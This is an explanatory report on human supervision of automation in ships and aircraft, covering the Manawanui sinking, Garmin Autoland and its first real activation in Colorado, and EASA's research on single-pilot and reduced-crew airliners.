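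STN Atlas later reprogrammed its systems to use a newer data standard and took steps to prevent people from connecting receivers that could switch to dead reckoning. The NTSB recommended that bridge systems compare independent position sources, which also helps against jamming and spoofing of satellite signals. It also recommended that critical alarms continue until someone silences them, and wanted manufacturers to analyze how each component could fail and what would happen if it did, as the aviation industry already did. The officers had learned the system on the job, with no formal course or test, and the NTSB asked the cruise line to provide proper training.

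### HMNZS Manawanui

On 5 October 2024 the New Zealand navy ship Manawanui was surveying the seabed beside a reef off Upolu, Samoa, with 75 people on board. Two azimuth thrusters (propellers on swivelling mounts) drove and steered the ship. Both turned as ordered when the officer of the watch steered by hand, but in autopilot the starboard thruster made the small movements needed to hold the selected heading. That evening he had been steering by hand in the turns and using the autopilot on the straight survey lines.

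The New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry* reconstructed the sequence from the ship's voyage data recorder.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:11:13 | The ship turns by hand onto a heading of 340 degrees, towards the reef. |
| About 18:13:08 | The autopilot is on again. |
| 18:14:47 | The officer of the watch orders a turn to starboard. The thrusters do not follow. |
| 18:15:57 | He tells his supervisor that there is "no steering to starboard". |
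| 18:16:43 | He orders the thrusters astern at 80 per cent power, and soon at 100 per cent. They keep pushing ahead. |
| 18:17:59 | The ship hits the reef at about 10.7 knots. |
| 18:27:40 | Someone has disengaged the autopilot, and control returns. |

The New Zealand Defence Force's *Details from interim Court of Inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident released* (2024) confirmed that the officers believed the thruster controls had failed. The autopilot was actually still holding the heading. It kept the thrusters pointing ahead while the officer of the watch raised the power to turn or stop, so the ship accelerated towards the reef. The recorder shows a clear gap between the angle he ordered and the angle of the thrusters, which either a failed control or an engaged autopilot would produce. The ship had sailed from New Zealand a day late because of a thruster defect, which may have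 made another one seem likely, although the Court did not list it as a contributing factor.

Some witnesses disputed the cause, and the Court decided it on the balance of probabilities. Its conclusion is convincing because the thrusters moved in the pattern typical of the autopilot and responded again once it was off. The Court also found no evidence of a power, steering or control failure.

Manawanui's officers thought a thruster had failed, and the first step in the navy's drill for that fault was to take the ship out of autopilot. Doing so would have exposed their mistake and fixed the real problem. They had a little over three minutes between the first failed turn and the reef, and spent them trying more power, the bow thruster, full astern and an emergency shutdown, and calling for the captain and the anchors. On the recording, nobody suggests taking the ship out of "auto" until 18:27:34,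 more than nine minutes after the first impact. Everyone got off safely, but the ship caught fire, capsized and sank.

The officer of the watch held the navy's endorsement for operating this ship, but his supervisor and the commanding officer did not. The supervisor had also not finished all the courses on the thrusters. The crew had planned to practise machinery breakdowns that morning, but cancelled the drill because they were so close to the reef.

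In the New Zealand Defence Force's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025), the navy said it had updated its procedures for critical incidents, reviewed its risk management and audited its training. Its chief also pointed out that the fleet's ships have little in common, so sailors must learn new procedures each time they change ships. The announced measures are sensible, but none would make it more obvious to the person steering that the autopilot is engaged.

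### Why attentive people miss it

Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mostly about industrial plants. Designers automate a task because they consider the human operator unreliable and the machine better at the job, but they then leave the operator to supervise the machine and handle whatever they could not automate. Bainbridge cited wartime research suggesting that even a motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Skills also fade without use, and an operator who has had less practice must take over when something has gone wrong and the task requires more skill than usual. In its manual for Royal Majesty's autopilot, STN Atlas had also warned that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly.

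The best-known experiment on complacency is in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), which the NTSB cited in its investigation. In the main experiment, 24 people without flying experience used a simplified flight simulator. They did a steering task and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. Participants whose system had constant reliability caught only about a third of the faults it missed, while those whose system kept changing in reliability caught about four-fifths. In a second experiment, 16 people who only had to watch the gauges detected the missed faults very well.

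The participants were novices in 30-minute sessions, so the percentages do not carry over to ships' officers. But they neglected a steady system when they had other work to do, much as Royal Majesty's officers read the coordinates for their chart and overlooked the letters on the same small screen. The experiment does less to explain the behaviour of the second officer, who dismissed direct reports that something was wrong.

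Air France 447 and Manawanui both involved a sudden change. Startle is a brief, involuntary reaction to something abrupt, such as an alarm. Surprise lasts longer. It occurs when events do not fit a person's understanding and continues until they find a better explanation. BEA found the pilot's first hard pull on the controls fairly easy to understand as a startled reaction, but found his continued pulling harder to understand. Surprise explains the continued pulling better, since neither pilot found an explanation for the warnings that made sense. On Manawanui, the officers found an explanation quickly and stayed with it.

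In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams tested how surprise affects pilots' responses to emergencies. They gave 18 working airline pilots emergencies in a Boeing 747 simulator, including a stall, first as practised in training and then in less predictable forms. The pilots handled the familiar versions well and in much the same way. Their responses to the unexpected versions were less appropriate and varied greatly between pilots. Passing a routine simulator check is therefore weak evidence that a pilot will cope with the same failure in service.

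### Would more manual practice help?

After accidents like these, people often propose that crews switch off the automation more often and practise. There is good evidence that practice preserves handling skill. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator, without a flight director. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. The Air France pilot who was flying had made one landing in the previous 30 days. His control movements were far too large for high altitude, where airline pilots get almost no chance to fly by hand, and simulator practice might have helped.

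Handling is only part of flying manually, though. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven, Recker and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' handling skills were mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental work, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what came next and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots who let their minds wander while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these mental tasks.

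The two ship accidents support this finding. Royal Majesty's crew had the skill to steer, and they plotted the ship's position by hand every hour, but they used only the GPS, so the plots could not reveal its error. Manawanui's officer of the watch had steered by hand less than two minutes before the autopilot came on for the last time. More practice at steering by hand would not have helped him know which mode the ship was in, and every extra switch between modes was another chance to lose track.

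Practice in diagnosing faults looks more promising, provided that the crew cannot predict the fault. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), Landman, van Oorschot, van Paassen and colleagues gave two groups of ten pilots the same control problems in a simulator, in a predictable form for one group and in varied, unpredictable forms for the other. The second group took longer to identify the faults during training, but understood and handled a surprise test better afterwards. The study tested only twenty pilots, soon after training, so it does not show that the benefit lasts. Bainbridge had warned that unforeseen faults cannot be simulated, and BEA concluded that airspeed can be lost in too many ways for training to cover them all.

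## Garmin Autoland, an emergency system that takes over from the pilot

Garmin Autoland is an emergency system for small aircraft. If the pilot is too ill or too short of oxygen to fly, the system can choose an airport, fly there and land. This reverses the roles in the accidents described so far, where people were supposed to catch the failures of automation. Anyone still able to fly can switch Autoland off.

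The 1999 crash of a Learjet in South Dakota inspired Garmin Autoland. All six people on board died after a loss of cabin pressure had left the pilots unresponsive for nearly four hours. According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, Garmin began combining its autopilot, navigation and speech technology in about 2011 and made its first fully automatic landing in early 2016. The FAA first certified the system in 2020. In *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, Daleo (2026) counted more than 15 models that offer it and only one recorded activation in a real emergency. Ryan (2026) reported in *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval* that American and European regulators approved Autoland on the Pilatus PC-12 PRO, a single-engine turboprop, in September 2026.

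### From activation to engine shutdown

A pilot or passenger can start Autoland with a clearly marked button. According to *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, the system can also start by itself if the pilot has done nothing for a long time, if the autopilot has had to level an unstable aircraft and hold it level for a while, or if the cabin has lost pressure.

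If the cabin loses pressure, a separate function, Emergency Descent Mode, acts first. By default it turns the aircraft 90 degrees left and descends to 15,000 feet, where there is more oxygen, although manufacturers can change both settings. Autoland follows if the pilot does not respond. The wait is one minute on a King Air, according to Twin & Turbine (2023). A pause also allows the pilot to cancel an accidental activation. Depending on the aircraft, it lasts up to ten seconds after a button press and up to two minutes after an automatic start.

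Autoland then sets the transponder, which identifies the aircraft on radar, to the emergency code 7700 and broadcasts a mayday call on the pilot's last frequency. Unless terrain is close, it flies straight and level for 25 seconds to give controllers time to move other traffic. Meanwhile, it ranks the airports within 200 nautical miles, or within fuel range if that is shorter, by runway length and width, wind, weather, terrain and distance. An airport must have a published satellite-guided approach to be considered, and Autoland is unlikely to pick a government airfield or an airport with more than 15 million passengers a year. If it finds no suitable airport, it may climb and keep searching.

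Once Autoland has a destination, it uses a synthetic voice to broadcast the aircraft's registration, the words "pilot incapacitation", its position, the chosen runway and the minutes to landing. It repeats the broadcast every five minutes on 121.5 MHz, the emergency or "guard" frequency, and, once the aircraft is within 12 nautical miles of the airport, every 90 seconds on the airport's frequency.

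If the aircraft arrives too high or too fast, it circles in a holding pattern. Autoland lowers the flaps and landing gear, flies the approach, and uses satellite positioning and a radio altimeter to time the flare, when it raises the nose just before touchdown. It brakes along the centreline, stops on the runway and, on some aircraft, shuts down the engines.

Within 15 seconds of activation, the cockpit screens change to show passengers a map, the time remaining and simple instructions, which a voice also reads out. Franklin (2021), in *Emergency Autoland*, an article for EASA, stresses that anyone in a front seat must keep their hands and feet clear of the controls because they will move. Passengers in those seats can speak to air traffic controllers by following prompts on a touchscreen. Garmin designed this partly to keep frightened people away from the autopilot disconnect button on the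 control yoke, which cancels Autoland at once. Pressing the autopilot key on the panel has the same effect.

### Known limits

Autoland follows its own plan and has little information about what is happening around the aircraft. The table combines information from the British notice, Franklin's article and the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*.

| Situation | What Autoland does |
|---|---|
| Terrain and obstacles | Avoids those in its database, which may be out of date |
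| Bad weather | Avoids it if suitable data arrive by data link |
| Other aircraft | Does not detect or avoid them, and does not follow commands from the collision-avoidance system |
| Controllers' instructions | Does not act on them |
| Closed airport or runway | Recent software rejects airports clearly notified as closed, but some versions may still choose a closed runway |
| Vehicle or aircraft on the runway | Lands anyway, because it cannot break off an approach and go around |
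| Loss of satellite positioning | Flies straight on, without trying to land, until the signal returns |
| No fuel, jammed controls or failed avionics | May not work at all |

Autoland appears to be conventional software without machine learning. The Air Current calls it deterministic, meaning the same inputs always give the same result, and reports that Garmin needed an explainable algorithm for choosing the airport. Determinism alone does not rule out machine learning, since a trained neural network can also be deterministic, but engineers can specify and check an explicit ranking of runways line by line. The OECD's incident database nevertheless treats Autoland as AI. *First Real-World Use of AI Autoland System Safely Lands Plane After Emergency* (OECD, 2025) uses a definition of "AI incident" broad enough to include harm that a system prevented.

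### The landing in Colorado

On 20 December 2025 a Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop, took off from Aspen at 1:43 pm with two pilots and no passengers. A workshop had added Autoland to the 1984 aircraft in February 2025, according to King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*. As the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet, the cabin rapidly lost pressure, and both pilots put on oxygen masks. Emergency Descent Mode and Autoland engaged automatically, and the pilots left Autoland on. It landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, at 2:19 pm, according to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*.

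In *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation*, Thurber quotes Autoland's synthetic voice announcing "pilot incapacitation" and a landing in 19 minutes on the tower frequency. The tower controller told another pilot that the King Air had no radio. The controller later cleared the King Air to land on any runway, in case someone on board could hear, and told waiting traffic that the airport was closed.

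One of the King Air's pilots was talking, but on the guard frequency. Ryan Barstad, a corporate pilot flying nearby, heard someone report a loss of pressurisation in a voice that seemed to come from inside an oxygen mask. Another pilot recorded one of the King Air's crew explaining that they could communicate only on guard. They would have had to cancel Autoland to choose another frequency.

Most of the information about what happened in the cockpit comes from the operator, Buffalo River Aviation. The pilots had not spoken publicly by late January 2026. The FAA announced an investigation in a statement carried by AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes*. The NTSB said only that it was collecting information to decide whether the event met its criteria for an investigation, according to *La prima volta dell'autoland*. Neither agency appears to have published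 findings by early December 2026. Some pilots commenting online doubted that the cabin had lost pressure, but the masked voice that Barstad heard supports the operator's account.

The operator's statement gives little detail about the moment when Autoland engaged. If the aircraft behaved as the published descriptions say, then for a time after the emergency descent any response from the pilots would have kept Autoland from starting, and they would then have had another chance to cancel it. Autoland treats inaction as a sign of incapacity and cannot distinguish an unconscious pilot from one who is watching the screens without touching anything.

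### Should the crew have taken over?

Buffalo River's chief executive, Chris Townsley, said the pilots left the system on because the aircraft was in cloud and icing conditions over mountains, nobody knew why the cabin had lost pressure, and Garmin's emergency functions were "binary (all-or-nothing)". He said they "consciously elected" to keep every available tool and add no new variables. They monitored the system and were ready to take over, he said, and they acted under the US rule that lets a captain depart from other rules as far as an emergency requires.

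Critics thought two healthy pilots had given up their responsibility to fly the aircraft. The most detailed objection is a reader's comment on Ryan's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*. The reader calculated that the aircraft had stayed at about 18,000 feet for ten minutes, without cabin pressure, while it crossed a mountain range. A crew flying the aircraft themselves could have turned west towards lower ground and descended almost at once. No investigator has confirmed those figures, but they are consistent with a system that selects a good runway regardless of why the emergency began.

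Other pilots, commenting on Niles's *Autoland Crew 'Consciously' Let System Take Over*, objected to how the crew's decision affected everyone else. Controllers cleared airspace, and emergency crews stood by in case the pilots were unconscious. The King Air then stayed on the runway when its pilots could have taxied it clear. One commenter defended the crew, replying that withdrawing an emergency call halfway through might have caused more confusion than it prevented.

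Leaving Autoland engaged was a sensible precaution in the first few minutes, because oxygen masks do not guarantee that a crew will stay conscious. In 2007 the pilots of another King Air B200 depressurised it at 27,000 feet because of a cracked windshield, found that their oxygen was turned off, and passed out. They came round at 7,800 feet and landed, but the aircraft was a write-off. The case for leaving Autoland engaged was weaker once the aircraft was low enough for the pilots to breathe without masks. By then they could presumably have cancelled it, flown on with the ordinary autopilot and told the tower what had happened, although cloud and ice may still have been good reasons to avoid extra work.

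### What the controllers were told

The controllers acted correctly on false information. In *Emergency Autoland System* (2020), the FAA had told them to treat an automatic transmission as a declared emergency and warned that calls to the aircraft might go unanswered. British controllers have instructions to assume a medical emergency. None of the five messages Garmin programmed covers a conscious crew that has chosen to let the system land.

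Speaking on guard, the emergency frequency, was a poor substitute for speaking to the tower. In many places controllers are not required to listen to guard, and some cannot, according to *Air Traffic Management Considerations for Aircraft Autonomous Emergency Systems* (2026), a paper by the international controllers' federation, IFATCA. ICAO has no standard for the wording of these messages or for how such systems should behave. Participants in a European research project suggested a dedicated transponder code for incapacitated pilots but had not settled who is responsible for keeping other aircraft clear. IFATCA supports emergency landing systems and wants common procedures and training. The need for these is evident in its own paper, which states that Autoland can obey collision-avoidance commands, although the British and American authorities contradict this.

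The Air Current found that Garmin had spent less time on what a conscious pilot would want from the system, such as control of the radios. The Colorado incident would have been much less difficult if the system had offered a way to release the radios or correct the message without cancelling the landing. Garmin has said it will study activations for possible improvements, and its aviation head, Phil Straub, said the company was "learning from this event".

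### Why approval for emergencies only is easier

Airliners have used Category III systems to land automatically in fog for decades. These systems need two or three of each critical component, including autopilots and radio altimeters, and an airport with suitable navigation equipment. Straub told The Air Current that the full requirements, with a reliability target of 10⁻⁹, would have made Autoland impractical for most small aircraft. Garmin argued that a flight without a pilot able to fly was already "post-catastrophic", so a less reliable system could still save many of the people on board.

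A hypothetical calculation illustrates this argument. Suppose a lone pilot becomes incapacitated once in a million flight hours and, without an emergency system, the aircraft is then always lost. A system that fails one time in a hundred would reduce the rate of loss from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁸ per hour. If the same system made every routine landing, one an hour, with nobody able to take over, it would wreck an aircraft every hundred hours on average. It would have to be ten million times more reliable to meet the airliner limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

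The FAA and EASA broadly accepted the argument after working with Garmin. The European work began in 2017. Garmin still had to do extensive flight tests and analyse how the system could fail. In a test with French air traffic control, a Daher TBM 940 completed a landing without pilot intervention. Neither Garmin nor the FAA would say which requirements they had relaxed, so outsiders cannot judge how large the concession was.

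This argument does not apply to unwanted activation, which can happen on any flight. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2024), an unknown object struck a Cirrus SF50 jet on approach to Austin, Texas, in September 2024, and Autoland activated twice without a command, for ten seconds each time. The pilot landed safely. A pause and a cancel button protect against this failure, but both depend on an alert pilot.

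The Colorado crew also used Autoland outside the assumption on which it was approved. The King Air's flight manual limits the system to emergencies resulting from pilot incapacitation, though the FAA says a partially incapacitated pilot may use it. The two pilots were conscious and would very probably have managed the landing themselves, so Autoland might have been worse than they were, even though it is far better than no pilot. One successful landing cannot settle this, because it is statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 5 per cent. The evidence that the system works comes mainly from Garmin's tests.

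The manual also did not prepare pilots to supervise the landing. It describes Autoland only in outline and does not mention that the system cannot go around if the runway is blocked. The Air Current judged that the pilots would almost certainly have taken the blame for a crash, whether or not they had the information they needed. More crews may face the same choice. Cirrus's whole-aircraft parachute, introduced in 1998, drew similar criticism when pilots used it in situations they might have survived without it, but its use is now normal. Cirrus credits it with saving 270 lives.

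A company seeking approval for routine automated flight has to solve the problems that Garmin could set aside for an emergency system. Reliable Robotics is developing an autopilot for the Cessna Caravan that would handle every phase from taxi to landing, at first with a pilot on board and later with one on the ground. The autopilot has to meet the safety requirements for small aeroplanes and the existing standards for automatic landing. The company says it is spending much of its time on the controls and displays, so that a pilot can understand what the aircraft is doing and change it.

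## Airliners with one pilot at the controls and aircraft with the pilot on the ground

An airliner that routinely flies with fewer pilots at the controls has to be as safe as one with two, whereas Garmin Autoland, an emergency system that takes over from the pilot, only had to be better than having nobody able to fly. EASA commissioned research, led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, on whether airliners can meet that requirement, and published the results in June 2025.

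Researchers have examined two proposals for flying airliners with one pilot at the controls. In extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), both pilots are at the controls for take-off, climb, descent and landing, but during the cruise one flies alone while the other sleeps. In single-pilot operations, one pilot flies from take-off to landing with no other pilot in the cockpit.

Long flights now carry one or two extra pilots, so that two can stay on duty while the others rest. With eMCO, airlines could carry fewer. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes periods of 120 to 150 minutes in which one pilot is alone at the controls. European guidance already allows "controlled rest", in which a tired pilot naps for up to 45 minutes and then waits 20 minutes before taking control. Under eMCO, much longer rests would be planned.

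The researchers tested the idea in simulators of existing Airbus cockpits, which use conventional automation. Manufacturers gave the researchers few details of the systems they intend to add, so it is unclear whether those systems would use machine learning.

### Two simulator experiments

In *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, Niedermeier and Buch (2025) report on nine crews who flew an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. Each crew flew two scenarios. In one, a passenger fell ill, seemed to recover and then had a heart attack. In the other, two hydraulic systems failed, one after the other. The captain left to "rest" in a briefing room or coffee bar while the co-pilot flew alone. When the co-pilot called for help, the captain returned within a few minutes but was not supposed to act or join in decisions until 15 minutes after the call. The wait allowed for sleep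 inertia, the grogginess and impaired thinking that follow waking.

Those captains had not actually slept. *Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of sleep inertia"* (Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier, 2025) describes a smaller experiment in which five crews came to an A320 simulator at three in the morning, after about three and a half hours' sleep. Here the captain flew while the first officer slept in the cockpit seat, wearing electrodes that recorded brain activity. Two crews completed a 150-minute period as planned. For the other three, the researchers announced after 67 minutes that the destination airport had closed, which required the captain to wake the first officer. An engine fire followed three minutes later.

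Both groups are too small for reliable statistics. They can reveal problems, but not how often those problems would occur in service.

### If the pilot flying becomes incapacitated

Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs*, refer to a "1% rule" for limiting pilots' medical risk. The usual reasoning behind the rule depends on a second pilot. A 1 per cent chance of incapacitation in a year is roughly 10⁻⁶ per hour. If a tenth of flying time is close enough to the ground for a sudden collapse to be critical, the risk of a critical collapse is 10⁻⁷ per hour. If the other pilot then fails to save the aircraft one time in a hundred, the risk of losing it is 10⁻⁹ per hour, the limit for a catastrophic failure. Without a second pilot or any substitute, a collapse at any point in the flight leaves nobody to land the aircraft, so the risk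 is 10⁻⁶ per hour, a thousand times the limit.

In American accident data from 1980 to 1989, pilots became incapacitated 32 times on charter and other on-demand commercial flights, and 32 people died, all on flights with a single pilot. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases in the same period, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft every time.

Sudden collapse is rare, but partial incapacitation is much more common. In a survey for the project, pilots reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would notice it once or twice a year. The survey did not define subtle incapacitation, and the answers probably include severe tiredness.

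During an eMCO cruise, the autopilot should keep the aircraft stable while the resting pilot wakes up, but something must first detect that the pilot at the controls is incapacitated. In a 1971 simulator study, pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice a colleague's subtle incapacitation, and 90 seconds on average. Zon and Roelen concluded that no available equipment matches this. Eyelid-tracking cameras may not work well with sunglasses or changing light, and pilots are unlikely to accept electrodes. Monitoring for unusual control inputs reveals little during a cruise in which the pilot has nothing to do. Cabin crew could check every 15 minutes, but they might miss subtle signs, and some cargo flights have no cabin crew.

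If a lone pilot became incapacitated during take-off or landing, this would have to be detected almost instantly. The aircraft would then have to complete or abandon the take-off, choose an airport and land by itself. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck point out that an aircraft able to do all this is already capable of autonomous flight. The pilot would mostly monitor it, and would be useful for making decisions in situations nobody had foreseen.

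### Waking up, staying awake and going to the toilet

Earlier research suggests that sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes. In the A320 experiment, the pilots whose sleep the researchers could measure had been awake for about four minutes when the engine caught fire. The three crews with a newly woken pilot took an average of one minute to press the fire button, about as long as the two crews that had been back together for 40 minutes. But one of the three woken pilots judged himself unfit to act, and his captain did both jobs.

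This result is only mildly reassuring. An engine fire has a clear warning and a well-rehearsed checklist, and sleep inertia generally affects accuracy more than speed. The pilots had also woken from light sleep in the morning, which is an easier test than waking from deep sleep in the middle of the night.

A sleeping pilot would have even less time to respond to a loss of cabin pressure. After a rapid decompression at 35,000 feet, a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. The pilot would have to wake, understand what had happened and put on a mask within that time, and Zon and Roelen doubted whether this was feasible.

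The pilot who stays awake may be in no better condition. Four of the five captains in the A320 experiment reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. The pilots had started the day short of sleep and could not have coffee or food, and no comparison crew flew the same route with both pilots awake, so the experiment does not show how much of the fatigue came from being alone. Existing data cannot show this either, because findings from today's long-haul flights do not apply to reduced crews, according to a separate project report published by EASA.

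Toilet breaks are another obstacle. The pilot flying has to stay strapped in, in case of turbulence, but healthy pilots go a little over two hours between toilet breaks on average, and some medical conditions shorten the interval. If the pilot flying cannot wait, one pilot is out of the cockpit and the other may still be half asleep. Participants in the A320 experiment thought this might be a bigger problem than fatigue.

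### Decisions without a second opinion

In the A350 experiment, pilots flying alone gave the medical emergency a median score of 3 out of 10 for mental demand and the hydraulic failures a median of 7.9. Two pilots gave the failures a 10 and two gave them a zero. One pilot accidentally switched off the autopilot seconds after the first failure and noticed only because another warning sounded.

All nine carried out the failure checklists correctly. They had more trouble deciding where to land. On eight of the 18 flights, the co-pilot chose a diversion without waiting for the captain to return and complete the recovery period, and on four of those the crew later changed that decision. One co-pilot had turned towards Lisbon without noticing that strong crosswinds had closed the airport. He discovered the mistake while explaining his decision to the captain. A computer could have checked whether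 the airport was open, and several pilots asked for a system that would suggest alternates. But Zon and Roelen found no technology that could replace a second pilot's check on every task and decision.

The 15-minute recovery period did not work as a safeguard. Captains started to help before it ended in five of the nine medical flights and six of the nine hydraulic flights, for example by calculating landing distances or joining in the decision. Many called the wait artificial. Their impatience is understandable, since a captain is responsible for the aircraft and these captains were wide awake. But people judge their own sleep inertia poorly, so letting each pilot decide when to take part would not be safe either.

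The pilot flying must also decide when to wake the other pilot. In the medical scenario, four co-pilots called the captain after the first or second report from the cabin, and five waited until a doctor asked for an immediate landing. Pilots said that on a real flight they might hesitate to wake a captain for something that could turn out to be minor.

### EASA's decision and the two sides' arguments

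Zon and Roelen concluded that eMCO could not currently be shown to be as safe as flying with two pilots, mainly because of incapacitation, sleep inertia and the lack of cross-checks. EASA accepted that it needs more research and new technology before it can recommend a change, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025). The agency set no timetable for new rules and called single-pilot airliners "not foreseeable in the next decade", quoted in AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns*.

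In September 2026, the US FAA withdrew permission for one pilot to fly certain Cessna Citation business jets, citing safety and "widespread noncompliance" with the former rules (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). The 40-year-old exemption covered about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). These jets are far smaller than airliners, but the decision raises a problem that also appeared in the A350 simulator, which is that a rule meant to make up for a missing pilot gives no protection if pilots do not follow it.

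Manufacturers argue that cockpits are already highly automated and that better systems could make up for the absent pilot. Airbus's stated aims include detecting incapacitation and drowsiness, reducing workload, helping the pilot manage failures and allowing a safe toilet break. The A350 results support part of this argument. One pilot could manage a quiet cruise and even a double hydraulic failure, as long as the autopilot kept working. Participants said the same failures would have been much harder in an older Airbus. But the argument depends on systems that manufacturers did not describe in enough detail for the researchers to assess.

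The promised benefits are also uncertain. The two pilots who completed the planned rest slept for an average of 99 minutes, but only one was clearly less tired than his captain afterwards. Zon and Roelen expected no economic benefit unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' duty hours. If airlines then planned longer flights around these rests, an interrupted rest could leave the crew legally unable to reach the destination. Pilots feared that this risk would make them more reluctant to wake a resting colleague.

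Pilot unions welcomed the findings. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, said its concerns were "now supported by science", in a statement carried by Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2025), from the North American pilots' union ALPA, summarises the medical objections, listing unreliable sensors, the lack of relevant fatigue data and the need for toilet breaks. The project's findings agree on all three. The International Transport Workers' Federation has since joined the campaign for two pilots, according to its *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*.

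The unions have jobs to protect, but on present evidence they have the better case. However, the researchers did not measure an increase in accidents, and failing to show that future cockpits will be as safe as current ones does not prove that they will be unsafe. A second pilot also does not guarantee a correct diagnosis, as Air France 447 showed. Airbus responded to the findings by saying it wanted "a well-rested and competent human pilot in command" for the foreseeable future, without specifying how many pilots there should be.

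### What could replace the second pilot

For flights with one pilot throughout, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck reviewed several designs from earlier research. The table sets them beside eMCO.

| Design | What replaces the second pilot | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| eMCO | Automation, until the resting pilot is ready | Waking and briefing the resting pilot takes time |
| Single pilot in an unchanged airliner | Nothing | Nobody can fly if the pilot is incapacitated |
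| Single pilot with a trained back-up on board | A flight attendant or other employee | The back-up must stay in practice and adds cost |
| Single pilot with more automation | A system that can fly and land by itself | It cannot match a pilot's judgement in unforeseen emergencies |
| Single pilot with support from the ground | An operator who monitors several flights and helps when needed | The data link may fail, and workload can rise suddenly |

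Flying without a replacement for the second pilot is acceptable in some small aircraft because regulators tolerate a higher risk when fewer people are on board. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck rejected this option for airliners. They also saw no benefit in a full-time ground operator dedicated to one flight, since the airline would still employ two pilots for each flight and communication between them would be harder.

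A ground operator who covers several flights could reduce staffing and offer a second opinion, which automation does poorly. But two flights may need help at once, and an operator who has watched uneventful flights for hours may have trouble taking over quickly. The aircraft would also need to land itself if its pilot became incapacitated while the link to the ground was down, so a ground operator can supplement the automation but cannot replace it.

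### When the link to the ground fails

Aircraft with no pilot on board already need a plan for lost link, the loss of the data connection to their operator. Procedures vary by aircraft but usually follow similar steps, which conventional software can carry out.

1. **Detection.** The aircraft and the ground station both expect regular messages from each other. If the messages stop or arrive corrupted, each starts a timer.
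2. **Waiting period.** The aircraft continues as planned for a set time, because many interruptions are brief. A turn, for example, may put the wing between the antenna and the satellite. The wait has to be shorter near an airport than over an empty ocean.
3. **Transponder code.** When the time runs out, the aircraft changes its transponder code to alert controllers. In the United States the code for lost link is 7400, separate from the general emergency code, 7700.
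4. **Pre-programmed route.** The aircraft may climb to regain radio contact, or fly to a safe holding point and circle while it tries to reconnect. The remote pilot has to update this route during the flight, since one that was safe at take-off may later cross high ground or busy airspace.
5. **Coordination.** The remote pilot telephones the controllers and tells them what the aircraft will do and when. The controllers cannot redirect it, so they move other traffic out of its way. If it departs from the programmed route, they treat it as an emergency.
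6. **Landing or termination.** If the link returns, the pilot resumes control. Otherwise the aircraft lands automatically, if it can, or ends the flight over an area chosen in advance, by parachute or a deliberate crash.

An aircraft that carries people must be able to reach a runway or landing pad without its link to the pilot on the ground, because deliberately crashing it is not an option.

The lost-link procedure also assumes that the rest of the aircraft is working. In April 2006 a US border patrol Predator B drone crashed near Nogales, Arizona, after its pilot's console locked up. The pilot switched to a second console without first matching its levers to those on the first, and one lever was in the position that cuts off fuel, so the engine stopped. The crew did not know why the drone was losing height, and they shut down the ground link to make the drone start its lost-link procedure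 and climb. It could not climb without an engine, and it switched off its transponder to save electrical power. The NTSB attributed the accident to the pilot's failure to follow the checklist for changing consoles.

### An aircraft approved to carry passengers without a pilot

China's aviation authority issued a type certificate in October 2023 for the EHang EH216-S, a small electric aircraft with 16 propellers and two passenger seats. Passengers have no flight controls. The aircraft follows a preset route, and staff in a ground control centre monitor it and can intervene. The authority wrote special conditions for this aircraft because the existing design rules were meant for aircraft with a pilot on board.

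The EH216-S therefore replaces both pilots with automation and remote supervision, a bigger step than either proposal that EASA studied. But its flights are much simpler than an airliner's. They are short and at low altitude, follow routes that the operator can survey beforehand, and are never hours from a landing site. Each flight also puts fewer people at risk. Approval of such an aircraft is weak evidence about whether an airliner could cross an ocean with one pilot.

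In March 2025 the Chinese authority also issued air operator certificates that allowed two companies, one of them an EHang subsidiary, to carry paying passengers in the aircraft. Operators in Europe or the United States would need approval from their own authorities.

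## European and American rules for AI in aircraft

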